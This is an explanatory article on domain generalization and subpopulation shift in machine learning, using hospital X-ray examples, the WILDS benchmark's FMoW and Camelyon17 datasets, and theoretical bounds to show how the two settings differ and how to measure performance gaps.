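# Domain generalization and subpopulation shift: definitions, medical and text examples, and how they differ in practice

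## What the two terms mean

Domain generalization and subpopulation shift are two machine learning settings in which a model is used on data that differ from its training data. In domain generalization, the new data come from sources absent from training, such as a hospital whose records the developers never had. In subpopulation shift, every kind of case also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions, and researchers usually judge the model by the group it handles worst. Both tend to lower accuracy, but they call for different tests, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

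### Training, test data and distribution shift

Take a classifier that reads a chest X-ray and returns a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Inside it is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them on X-rays that doctors have already labelled. A loss function scores each prediction: the loss is small if the model gave the right label a high probability, and large if it was confident and wrong. The standard way to train, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training examples and searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

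$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of examples, x_i and y_i for the i-th input and its label, and ℓ for the loss.

A model can reach a low training loss partly by memorizing its examples, so developers hold out some labelled X-rays as a test set and report accuracy on those. They usually hold out another portion, the validation set, to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. This choice is called model selection.

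Suppose someone randomly splits one pile of X-rays into these portions. The test set then follows the same distribution as the training set, meaning that every kind of image and label has the same probability of appearing in both. Such test data are in-distribution, and accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on further X-rays from the same pile. A distribution shift is any mismatch between the training and test distributions. The test data are then out-of-distribution, and the estimate is no longer justified. ERM does not guard against this because its formula includes only the average over the training examples.

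### Both settings in one notation

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, defined the two settings in the same terms. WILDS is a benchmark, a fixed collection of datasets, splits and metrics for comparing methods, and all its shifts come from real applications. Each example in it belongs to a domain d, which might be a hospital, a camera or a year. Each domain has its own distribution P_d over inputs and labels together, so two hospitals can differ in how their images look, in how common the disease is, or in how the one relates to the other. The training and test distributions are mixtures of these domains:

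$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The mixture weights q_d are the shares that the domains contribute. They are never negative and they add up to 1. Between training and test the P_d stay as they are and only the weights change. (A real hospital changes over the years, of course. One can fit that into the scheme by treating the hospital in 2019 and the same hospital in 2024 as two domains.)

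A domain with weight zero is absent. Write D^train for the set of domains with a positive weight in training, and D^test for those with a positive weight at test time. The definitions are then short:

- Domain generalization: D^train and D^test have no domain in common. The usual score is the average error over the test distribution.
- Subpopulation shift: D^test lies inside D^train. The usual score is the maximum error over the domains in D^test, in other words the error in the worst group.

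In both settings, developers may use the domain labels during training. For subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues also assume that the domain label is missing at test time, so the model has to predict from the X-ray alone.

In an invented example, hospitals A, B and C supply 70%, 20% and 10% of a model's training data. After training, the model is right for 95% of new patients at A, 90% at B and 70% at C.

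| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 70% | |
| Weights in training | 70% | 20% | 10% | 91.5% |
| Weights after a shift | 20% | 20% | 60% | 79% |

With the training weights, the average accuracy is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 91.5%. If the weights change to 20%, 20% and 60%, so that most patients come from C, the average falls to 79%, even though the model and its accuracy at each hospital have not changed. The worst-group accuracy is 70% in both cases. Because an average can't be lower than its lowest value, the model's average accuracy will be at least 70% for any mix of these three hospitals. This makes worst-group accuracy useful to report when nobody knows what the future mix will be.

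The weights also help explain why the model does so badly at C. ERM minimizes the sum of each hospital's average loss times its training weight. If we use error as a stand-in for loss, reducing error by one point lowers that sum by 0.7 points at A but only 0.1 at C. ERM would therefore accept six more points of error at C in exchange for one fewer at A. The weights may not be the only cause, because C's X-rays might also be harder to read, and that possibility matters a good deal for measurement.

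The numbers in the table don't determine the model's accuracy at a new hospital, D, because P_D has weight zero in the training mixture. Accuracy might reach 93% if D has the same scanners and the same sort of patients as A. It might be only 55%, below the worst-group figure of 70%, if D marks its X-rays in a way that doesn't appear in the training data. Estimating accuracy at D requires either labelled patients from D or a reasoned assumption about how D resembles the other hospitals.

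The definition of domain generalization has stayed much the same since. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it as learning from several source domains to predict in an unseen target domain, and they treat ERM on the pooled sources as the approach to improve upon. Their own method, however, uses unlabelled inputs from the "unseen" target. It trains one classifier per source domain, then weights the classifiers at prediction time by comparing a batch of target inputs with each source. It uses no target labels, and the fitted parameters stay fixed. In the hospital example, it would need a batch of X-rays from D before it could predict, but no diagnoses. Predicting for the first patient at D, before any such batch exists, is a stricter version of the problem.

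### Two points on which the wording varies

A common shorthand describes domain generalization as training on a subset of domains and testing on the wider population, which may include the training hospitals. Suppose 80% of the test patients come from A, B and C in the old proportions, and 20% from D, where the model is right 60% of the time. The overall score is 0.8 × 91.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 85.2%, which looks like a modest drop from 91.5%. Another model, with 87% at the old hospitals and 78% at D, would also score 85.2%, though it is far better for anyone at D. If the system will serve that mix of hospitals, 85.2% is a correct forecast of its average accuracy, but it doesn't measure generalization to new domains. That requires a test set without the old hospitals, or at least a separate score for D.

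Definitions of subpopulation shift also vary. *Wilds*, the benchmark paper by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, says in a workshop version that "the test distribution is a subpopulation of the training distribution". Read literally, this means a test on hospital C alone. The caption of the first figure in that version is broader, saying that training and test domains overlap but "their relative proportions differ", and the definition by mixture weights follows the caption. The two wordings are compatible, because a test on C alone is the extreme case of changed proportions, with weights of 0, 0 and 1. Testing each hospital in turn and keeping the lowest score gives the worst-group accuracy. The wording matters more when someone changes the mix and reports the new average, which here is 79% and depends on the chosen weights, instead of the worst-group accuracy of 70%. Some later authors also apply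 the term to attributes that never occur in training, which the definition by weights excludes.

Whether a test measures domain generalization or subpopulation shift also depends on how the domains are defined. If the domains are hospitals, then D is a new domain. If they are age groups, the patients at D all belong to groups in the training data, although P_d for the over-seventies may differ between D and A. Subpopulation shift assumes that each P_d stays fixed, and a test that spans several hospitals or years can easily break that assumption.

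### Hybrid settings: new years and the worst region

Many practical problems combine the two. A health service might want to know how well a model performs for the worst-served age group at a hospital that supplied no training data. Koh and colleagues call this a hybrid, and their clearest example is a variant of the Functional Map of the World (FMoW) satellite image dataset.

The input is a colour satellite image, and the label is one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the main test set has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Images from the years in between are for validation. Each image comes from one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania. Training and test images show different places, so a model cannot do well by recognizing a building it saw in training.

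Each domain here combines a time period and a region. All the test domains are new because no training image comes from the later years, but all five regions occur in training, with far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from elsewhere. The score is the accuracy on later images in the region where the model does worst, so it reflects both the change in period and the imbalance between regions. A 2021 ERM model using DenseNet-121, a standard image network, reached 32.3%. A comparison model trained partly on images from the later period reached 48.6% on the same test images. Koh and colleagues use this as the in-distribution figure for comparison.

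Accuracy on the later images was lowest in Africa and between 55.4% and 59.1% in the other four regions. It is doubtful that ERM simply neglected Africa as a minority group with few training images, because on held-out images from 2002 to 2013 the same model scored 69.1% there, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. Oceania also had few training images, and its accuracy did not fall comparably. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period. They also point out that its mix of building types is very different from that of other regions, with many more single residential units and fewer recreational facilities. Neither is a tested cause. A test on new years that reported only average accuracy, or a test across regions that used only old years, would have missed most of the problem.

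This makes FMoW an awkward example of subpopulation shift on its own. In their conference slides for *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, David, Kundaje and colleagues introduced the term with this dataset, citing accuracy on the later images of 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa. In the earlier years, when the regions were just as unequal in size, accuracy was higher in Africa than in the Americas, where it was 61.4%. The slides later list FMoW as a hybrid, which is the better description.

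The two kinds of shift can make each other worse but do not always, so one has to test them together. In another WILDS dataset, a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and the score is the correlation between estimated and surveyed wealth (1 would be perfect). Moving to countries absent from training lowered the overall correlation from 0.82 to 0.78, but the correlation for the worse of the urban and rural groups fell three times as much, from 0.57 to 0.45. In a dataset of Amazon product reviews, by contrast, Koh and colleagues found about the same disparity between reviewers whether or not those reviewers appeared in the training data.

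### How large is the gap?

Accuracy under a shift is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the apparent drop by half or more. The usual method is to train a model once, score it on held-out data from the training distribution and on the shifted data, and subtract the second score from the first. Koh and colleagues call the first score train-to-train. This method needs no extra model and no training labels from the new domains, but the result combines the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

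In one WILDS dataset, the task is to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs. The model is trained on European fields and tested on fields from other parts of the world. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so a model might do worse there even if all its training photographs came from that region. To isolate the effect of the shift, one should therefore keep the test data fixed and vary the training data.

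In the hospital example, suppose the model scores 91.5% on held-out patients from A, B and C, and 80% at D, a gap of 11.5 points. Suppose a second model, trained on the same amount of data but with some of it from D, scores 84% on the same patients at D. Then only 4 of the 11.5 points come from D's absence in training. The other 7.5 remain even when the training data includes D, perhaps because D has older scanners, so they shouldn't be counted against a domain generalization method.

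Ideally, this comparison would train the second model on the test distribution alone. That requires as many labelled examples from the new domains as the original training set contains, and Koh and colleagues never had enough. They instead used a mixed-to-test comparison, which replaces part of the training set with data from the test distribution and keeps the total size the same. For FMoW, half of the images in the mixed training set came from 2002 to 2013 and half from later years. All the scores below are for ERM models.

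| Training images | Test images | Average accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 2002–2013 | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| 2002–2013 | Later years | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Half earlier, half later | 2002–2013 | 59.0% | 56.9% |
| Half earlier, half later | Later years | 57.4% | 48.6% |

The worst-region score falls by 26.0 points in the train-to-train comparison, from 58.3% to 32.3%, and by 16.3 points in the mixed-to-test comparison, from 48.6% to 32.3%. The larger figure is flawed because both the test images and the worst region change between the two scores. The worst region was one such as Europe on the earlier images, at about 58%, and Africa on the later ones. Africa's own score fell by almost 37 points.

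The figure of 16.3 is probably too low. The mixed model has to fit both periods with only half its images from the later one, so a model with a full training set of later images might well beat 48.6%. Koh and colleagues also tuned their settings for out-of-distribution accuracy and reused them for the comparison models, which shrinks all their gaps slightly. Still, the mixed model's results show something the train-to-train score cannot, that a single network of this type can do reasonably well on both periods. The original model's low score therefore does not come from the later images being too hard for it. The table also shows that training on later images does not remove the regional problem. The mixed model still trails its own average by 8.8 points in the worst region, compared with 1.4 points for the original model on the old images.

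A train-to-train comparison is good enough when the old and new domains are interchangeable. In the WILDS dataset of wildlife photos, the domains are 324 camera locations, randomly split into training, validation and test sets. With so many cameras and a random split, there is little reason to expect the test cameras to be harder as a group, so the fall from 47.0 to 31.0 in macro F1, a score that counts rare species as much as common ones, is a fair measure of how much worse the model does at new cameras. With only three or five hospitals, the differences between them do not average out in this way.

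For subpopulation shift, the most common comparison is between a model's average accuracy and its worst-group accuracy. In the hospital example, the gap is 91.5 − 70 = 21.5 points. This comparison requires no new training, which helps when the groups are too small to train on separately. It is also the least informative comparison about causes, because the groups differ in difficulty as well as in their share of the training data. If a model trained on plenty of patients from C reached only 72% there, C's small share of the training data would explain only 2 of the 21.5 points.

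Koh and colleagues found an extreme case of this in records of pedestrian stops by the New York police, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. (They oppose the policy and any such use of a model, and studied the records only as an example.) Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups. The groups with the worst results, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, made up more than 90% of the stops, and models trained specifically on them did no better. A shift in proportions had therefore not caused the disparity, and giving the worst group more weight in training would not have helped. The more likely cause was noisier data for those groups, possibly a result of biased policing.

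These cautions also apply to newer FMoW results. Since 2021, most work on the dataset has started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and scores have risen considerably. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) reports a worst-region accuracy of 46.0% on later images for a CLIP model trained further on FMoW, and up to 49.7% when its parameters are averaged with those of the original CLIP. *AutoFT* (2024) beat the previous best worst-region accuracy by 1.5 points. More recent figures are not always higher, because they depend on model size. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports 46.7% for a large version of CLIP that gets 16 unlabelled images from each new domain, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a best result of 42.8% for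 a smaller version.

Two of these papers report average accuracy on earlier images alongside worst-region accuracy on later ones. The difference was 27.3 points for the fine-tuned CLIP model of 2021 and 26.4 points for the best method of 2026, compared with 27.4 for the original ERM model. Accuracy has therefore risen by ten points or more while the difference has hardly changed. The two accuracies differ in both years and metric, and they are measured on different test images, so the stable difference does not establish that better pretraining leaves the effect of the shift unchanged. Without a mixed-to-test run for the CLIP models, we cannot tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the shift.

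## What training data can guarantee in each setting

When only the groups' shares change, there is a limit to how far accuracy can fall, such as the 70% floor in the three-hospital example. Knowing how much the shares change gives a tighter limit. For a hospital absent from training, any limit depends on an assumption about how hospitals resemble one another, which the training data can only partly support.

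### Known groups in new proportions

Write e_d for the model's error rate in group d and q_d for that group's share of the test data, as in the mixture notation above. The overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, and the shares add up to 1, so

$$\sum_d q_d\, e_d \;\le\; \sum_d q_d \max_k e_k \;=\; \max_k e_k$$

Changing the group proportions therefore cannot raise the error above that of the worst group. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) point out in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that the least favourable mixture always puts all its weight on a single group, so training a model for every possible mixture is the same as minimizing its worst-group error.

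This limit is often too pessimistic, because a hospital's patients rarely all come to belong to the worst group. A sharper bound takes the size of the change into account. Let Δ_d be the new share of group d minus its old share. These changes add up to zero, since whatever one group gains the others lose, and so subtracting a constant c from every group's error does not alter the sum of Δ_d e_d. Choose c halfway between the highest and lowest group errors. Every group's error then lies within half the gap of c, which gives

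$$\Big|\sum_d \Delta_d\, e_d\Big| = \Big|\sum_d \Delta_d\,(e_d - c)\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d |\Delta_d| \times \big(\max_k e_k - \min_k e_k\big)$$

Half the summed absolute change is the portion of the mix that has moved from some groups to others. In the three-hospital example, A's share falls by 50 points and C's rises by 50, so the portion is 0.5. The hospitals' error rates are 5%, 10% and 30%, so the gap between the best and worst is 25 points. The bound is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points, which equals the drop in accuracy from 91.5% to 79% because all the weight that moved went from the best hospital to the worst. If the same 50 points had gone from A to B, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.5 points, to 89%, and the bound would still have been 12.5 points.

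Both bounds hold for any model and any training method, provided each group's own distribution stays fixed and the metric is an average over individual cases. They therefore don't apply to the area under the curve (AUC), a common clinical metric that gives the probability that the model scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. For example, a model might give sick patients 0.3 and healthy ones 0.2 at one hospital, and 0.9 and 0.8 at another. The AUC is 1 at each hospital, but pooling the two in equal numbers lowers it to 0.75, because the first hospital's sick patients score below the second's healthy ones.

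A guarantee can also be valid but too weak to be of much use, because having a group in the training data is enough for the bound to apply but not for the model to do well on that group. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested TabPFN-3, a pretrained model that classifies a row of a table by comparing it with labelled examples. In their simulation, two groups each supplied 45% of the examples and two others 5% each. On test data with equal groups, average accuracy was about 66% and worst-group accuracy about 31%, so accuracy on any later mix of these groups would be at least about 31%. The model's internal weights suggest why worst-group accuracy was low. For the median test case from a majority group, examples from its own group carried 97% of the weight in the prediction, compared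 with only 23% for the median minority case.

### Why a new hospital has no such limit

For any trained classifier, there could be a hospital where the correct label is always the opposite of the model's output, making its error 100%. No number of X-rays from hospitals A, B and C can rule this out. Nobody expects to meet such a hospital, but excluding it requires an assumption. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) make the same point more generally in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, where they say that minimizing the worst error over all possible domains is impossible without restrictions on how domains may differ.

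*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines and measures two ways in which domains can differ. Both involve features that don't determine the label, such as the type of scanner or a marker on the film. The paper sets aside the features that do, such as signs of infection in the lungs.

- Diversity shift concerns features that occur only in training or only at test time. To compute it, add up the absolute differences between the training and test probabilities of all such features, and halve the total.
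- Correlation shift concerns features that occur in both. For each feature, add up the absolute differences between the training and test probabilities of each label given that feature. Multiply by the square root of the product of the feature's own training and test probabilities, so that rare features count for little. Then sum over the features and halve the total.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all X-rays carry a marker, both in training and at hospital D. In training, 90% of marked and 10% of unmarked X-rays show pneumonia, but at D, 50% of each group do. The correlation shift is then 0.4. If instead the only change were that 30% of D's X-rays came from a scanner absent from training, the diversity shift would be 0.15.

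The marker example is also a case of subpopulation shift if patients are grouped by both marker and diagnosis. The four groups make up 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the training data and 25% each at D, the same change as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. If the X-rays within each group look the same at D as in training, D is only a new mixture of known groups and both bounds apply. The new scanner creates a group that is absent from the training data, so the bounds don't cover it. Developers may therefore be able to treat a new hospital as a mixture of known groups, provided that they recorded the right attributes.

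To estimate the two shifts in real datasets, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples and analysed the features it used. They found mostly diversity shift in Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and mostly correlation shift in Colored MNIST, which contains digits coloured so that colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time. In their 2021 comparison, none of 15 specialized methods consistently beat ERM on both kinds of dataset. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that allow one classifier to be optimal in every training domain, raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 29.9% to 60.2%. On CelebA, a more realistic dataset of celebrity photos, IRM scored 85.4% and ERM scored 87.2%.

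### Assuming that domains are random draws

In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) treat the training and test domains as independent random draws from one population of domains. Their motivating case is flow cytometry, a technique that measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before making a diagnosis, a pathologist must pick out the relevant cell type by hand. Each patient is a domain because the cells of different patients follow different distributions, but the general pattern is similar enough that data from past patients should help identify the relevant cells in the next one.

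Under this assumption, domain generalization resembles ordinary statistics, with whole domains in place of single examples. It supports a statement about the average error over new domains, but that average can hide large differences between them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of hospitals and nothing but errors in the rest. In their toy example, one classifier has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, but a health service that wants no hospital above 30% needs the first.

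Dwork and colleagues study a method that minimizes the highest error among the training domains. They assume that at least one available classifier does reasonably well in every domain. They prove that the proportion of unseen domains where the chosen classifier misses its target shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training domains. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. If each hospital is a domain, adding more patients per hospital can't substitute for adding more hospitals.

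Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise between optimizing for the average domain and optimizing for the worst one. The developer chooses a proportion of domains, say 90%, and the method minimizes the error level that this proportion stays below. This is a sensible way to state what a health service wants, but estimating that level accurately takes many domains, and three hospitals are too few for a meaningful 90th percentile.

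### Assuming a stable relation between input and label

Another approach is to assume covariate shift, where the inputs change from one domain to another but the probability of each label given the input does not. Hospital D may have older patients than hospital A, but any particular X-ray is equally likely to show pneumonia at both. Under posterior drift, that probability changes, for example because D's radiologists diagnose pneumonia from faint shadows that A's would dismiss.

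Whether a model benefits from knowing where an X-ray comes from depends on which of these holds. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary pooled ERM with a version that also receives information about the domain, such as a description of the hospital or a sample of its unlabelled X-rays. The lowest possible error with this information is never higher than the lowest possible error without it. Under covariate shift the two are equal, because the X-ray already contains everything the hospital's identity could add. Smaller models may still gain, but only because they can't represent the best pooled classifier.

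Zhu and colleagues prove that, under posterior drift, domain information lowers the best possible error by at least γε/2. Here γ is the smallest margin between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels given the domain information, and ε is the chance that two random draws of that information would make different labels most likely for the same input. Suppose that half of all hospitals label a certain kind of X-ray "pneumonia" 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. For those X-rays, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed reduction in error is 20 percentage points. The actual reduction is 40 points, because a pooled model can be right only half the time and an informed one 90% of the time.

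Their experiments fit this pattern, though unevenly. In a sentiment dataset whose annotators often disagreed, adding each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. A detailed profile can nearly identify a person, so if the same people labelled both the training and test sentences, a gain that large would not carry over to new annotators. On Amazon reviews by people absent from training, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the shift between them can reasonably be called covariate shift. Adding a description of the style there raised accuracy by 0.4 points for a small CLIP model and not at all for a large one.

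Hospitals can easily differ in both ways. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data* lists differences in patient characteristics, in baseline risk, and in the relation between predictors and outcome, and notes that data from a single site can't reveal any of them. A difference in baseline risk alone is enough to cause posterior drift. If an X-ray pattern is nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it, a patient with the pattern has a 90% chance of pneumonia at a hospital where half the patients have it, but only 50% where one in ten does.

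Conflicting labels also limit what more data can do. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the error in new domains by terms that shrink as domains and examples accumulate, plus a term for the distance between the training and target distributions. Adding patients from the same hospitals does not reduce the distance term, and measuring it requires data from the target. The shrinking terms are also in doubt, because the proof assumes that a pooled classifier fits the training data at least as well as separate classifiers fitted to each domain, when the reverse is true. If half the hospitals label an X-ray one way and half the other, a pooled classifier will be wrong half the time, however much data it is trained on. The proof can be repaired when all domains share one labelling rule, which is again the assumption of a stable relation.

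A weaker assumption is that only some features have a stable relation to the label. Whether training can find them depends largely on how varied the training domains are. If the marker on the film predicts pneumonia equally well at every training hospital, no amount of data from those hospitals will show that the link is accidental. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, formalize this in a simplified linear model and conclude that a few diverse domains can be more useful than many similar ones. In one version of the model, doubling the difference between domains cuts the required number of examples to a quarter.

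Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where the data contain enough information for an exhaustive search to find the stable features, but no efficient algorithm can find them. This result concerns worst cases and depends on an unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard. It offers one possible reason, besides poor data or poor tuning, why methods that search for stable features have so often failed to beat ERM.

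### Assuming that new domains lie just beyond the old ones

We can also assume that a new domain differs from the training domains in the same directions as they differ from one another, but slightly more. In the version that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the mixture weights still add up to 1 but may be slightly negative. If the three hospitals' weights can go as low as −0.1, the worst case has weights of −0.1, −0.1 and 1.2, and an error of 1.2 × 30 − 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 34.5%. This bound extends beyond the known mixtures and is 4.5 points above the worst hospital's 30%. But to cover a hospital D with an error of 45%, the weights would have to go as low as −1/3, and we can't tell from the data from A, B and C how low to set them. Some of these combinations also imply negative probabilities, so they can't describe any real hospital.

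Rosenfeld and colleagues use the two kinds of mixture to test the common belief that ERM can interpolate between training domains but not extrapolate beyond them. They set up a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses a mixture of the domains, and the learner then sees the resulting loss and may update the model. The score is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight.

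With ordinary mixtures (interpolation), worst-case regret after T rounds grows at least as fast as log T under any strategy, and ERM on everything seen so far achieves that rate. With slightly negative weights (extrapolation), an adversary that reacts to the learner can make regret grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round doesn't shrink. If the adversary must fix its choices in advance, regret still grows at least as fast as √T in the worst case. ERM with added noise can match this rate, but it needs a solver for a difficult optimization problem, and guaranteeing any rate slower than T is NP-hard. Ignoring constants, the average regret per round after 100 rounds would be about 0.05 for interpolation and 0.1 for extrapolation against an adversary that fixes its choices in advance. Against such an adversary, extrapolation is much harder to compute than interpolation but doesn't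 need vastly more domains.

This result is more favourable to ERM than the hospital example might suggest, because the learner in the game gets feedback from every new domain, whereas a hospital that has just installed a model may have no labels for months. The proofs also assume losses with a single, well-curved minimum, which neural networks lack. Low regret only means doing about as well as the best single model, so if every model does badly at some hospital, ERM may too.

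### Counting patients and counting hospitals

All the bounds above use true error rates, but developers have only estimates. For a known group, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of patients tested. With 50 patients and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points. A 95% interval then runs from roughly 69% to 91%. Testing 1,000 patients from the same group would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

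The lowest measured accuracy among many small groups tends to be lower than the true worst-group accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of 50 patients, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 71% on average, purely by chance. With 500 patients per group, it will be about 77%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement (2022)* describes the same effect in summary measures of the gaps between groups, where every measure considered was too large in simulations. A simple precaution is to identify the worst group on the validation set and then measure its accuracy on the test set. This gives an unbiased estimate for that group, though the truly worst group may be a different one.

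For new hospitals, the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. Medical statisticians usually use internal-external cross-validation, which holds out each hospital in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single geographical split. It can be very informative when there are enough sites. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart failure study with 871,687 people from 225 general practices. Most datasets have far fewer sites. In *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, a study of emergency abdominal surgery, only seven of 11 centres had the 50 patients needed to be included in the cross-validation.

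Suppose three hospitals, each held out in turn, give accuracies of 88%, 82% and 70%, with enough patients that the error within each hospital is negligible. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 9.2 points. If accuracies across hospitals follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth hospital is 80% plus or minus 46 points, which rules out very little. With ten hospitals and the same spread, the interval would be plus or minus 22 points. Even with hundreds of hospitals, it would not fall below plus or minus 18 points, because adding hospitals doesn't reduce the real differences between them.

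When a hospital has few patients, a poor result there could mean that the model doesn't suit the hospital or that the sample was unlucky. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a consistent AUC of about 0.82 across held-out hospitals, but the agreement between average predicted risk and the actual rate of complications varied widely, mostly because of one hospital with few patients. Telling the two explanations apart would require data from more of that hospital's patients.

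A pass-or-fail test has the same weakness. If 45% of all hospitals would fail a given accuracy target, five hospitals drawn at random would still all pass about 5% of the time. Five passes out of five therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 45% of hospitals would fail. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 hospitals that all pass. The hospitals must also be a random sample of the places where the model will be used. If they are all large teaching hospitals that agreed to share their data, the calculation doesn't apply to a small rural hospital.

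## Detecting tumours in slides from a hospital not seen in training

Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of lymph node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, is one of the cleanest examples of domain generalization in real medical data. The labelling rule is the same everywhere, half the images from each hospital show tumour, and the test hospital is absent from training. In 2021, a standard network correctly classified 93.2% of images from its training hospitals but only 70.3% from the new one. CORAL and invariant risk minimization (IRM), two general methods for learning features that hold across hospitals, did worse on the new hospital. Training that targets differences in tissue staining has since recovered most of the lost accuracy.

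### Fifty slides from five hospitals

When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches nearby lymph nodes first, so pathologists look for it in thin slices of those nodes. A laboratory stains each slice, which turns cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink, and a scanner then produces a very large digital image of the slide. The exact colours depend on the laboratory's chemicals and timing and on the scanner. Earlier work on similar datasets suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals.

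Koh and colleagues started from 50 slides, ten per hospital, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours, and cut each slide into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as "tumour" if its central 32 by 32 pixels include at least one pixel of tumour. Normal patches far outnumber tumour patches, so they kept only enough normal patches to give each hospital equal numbers of both. Guessing therefore scores 50%, and average accuracy is a reasonable metric.

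| Use | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Out-of-distribution validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

(The released files number the hospitals from 0 to 4. According to *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026), hospitals 0, 3 and 4 are the training hospitals.)

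Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive, so accuracy there may well be lower than at a typical new hospital. The in-distribution validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so accuracy on them is probably higher than it would be for new patients at the same three hospitals.

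### How much the baseline varies

The 2021 baseline is a DenseNet-121 network trained from scratch with ERM. Koh and colleagues trained it ten times, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the training data. Average accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

The standard deviation across the ten runs was 6.4 points at the fifth hospital, so two identical training runs could easily differ by nine or ten points. All ten were tested on the same patches, so the spread comes from training, not the choice of patients. Some runs did well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using only the training and validation data. They ask anyone submitting results on this dataset to report ten runs instead of the usual three.

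The choice of validation data also changes the result. For the figures above, Koh and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by accuracy at the fourth hospital, which was outside the training set. When they used the in-distribution validation patches instead, accuracy rose 5.5 points to 98.7% at the training hospitals and fell 4.5 points to 65.8% at the fifth, widening the gap from 22.9 to 32.9 points.

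Others have repeated the baseline with similar results. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the same type of network, selected on in-distribution data, scored 96.6% on validation patches from the training hospitals but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

### Is the fifth hospital simply harder?

Koh and colleagues ran a small mixed-to-test comparison to check whether the fifth hospital's tissue is harder to classify. They moved one randomly chosen slide from the test set to the training set and tested on the other nine. That slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the original test set and less than 2% of the enlarged training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

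At least part of the drop therefore occurs because the hospital was not in the training data. The 12-point gain probably underestimates that part, since one slide can't represent all the variation at a hospital. The gain is also imprecise, because the standard deviation across runs was 9.8 points with the extra slide, and a different slide might have produced a larger or smaller one.

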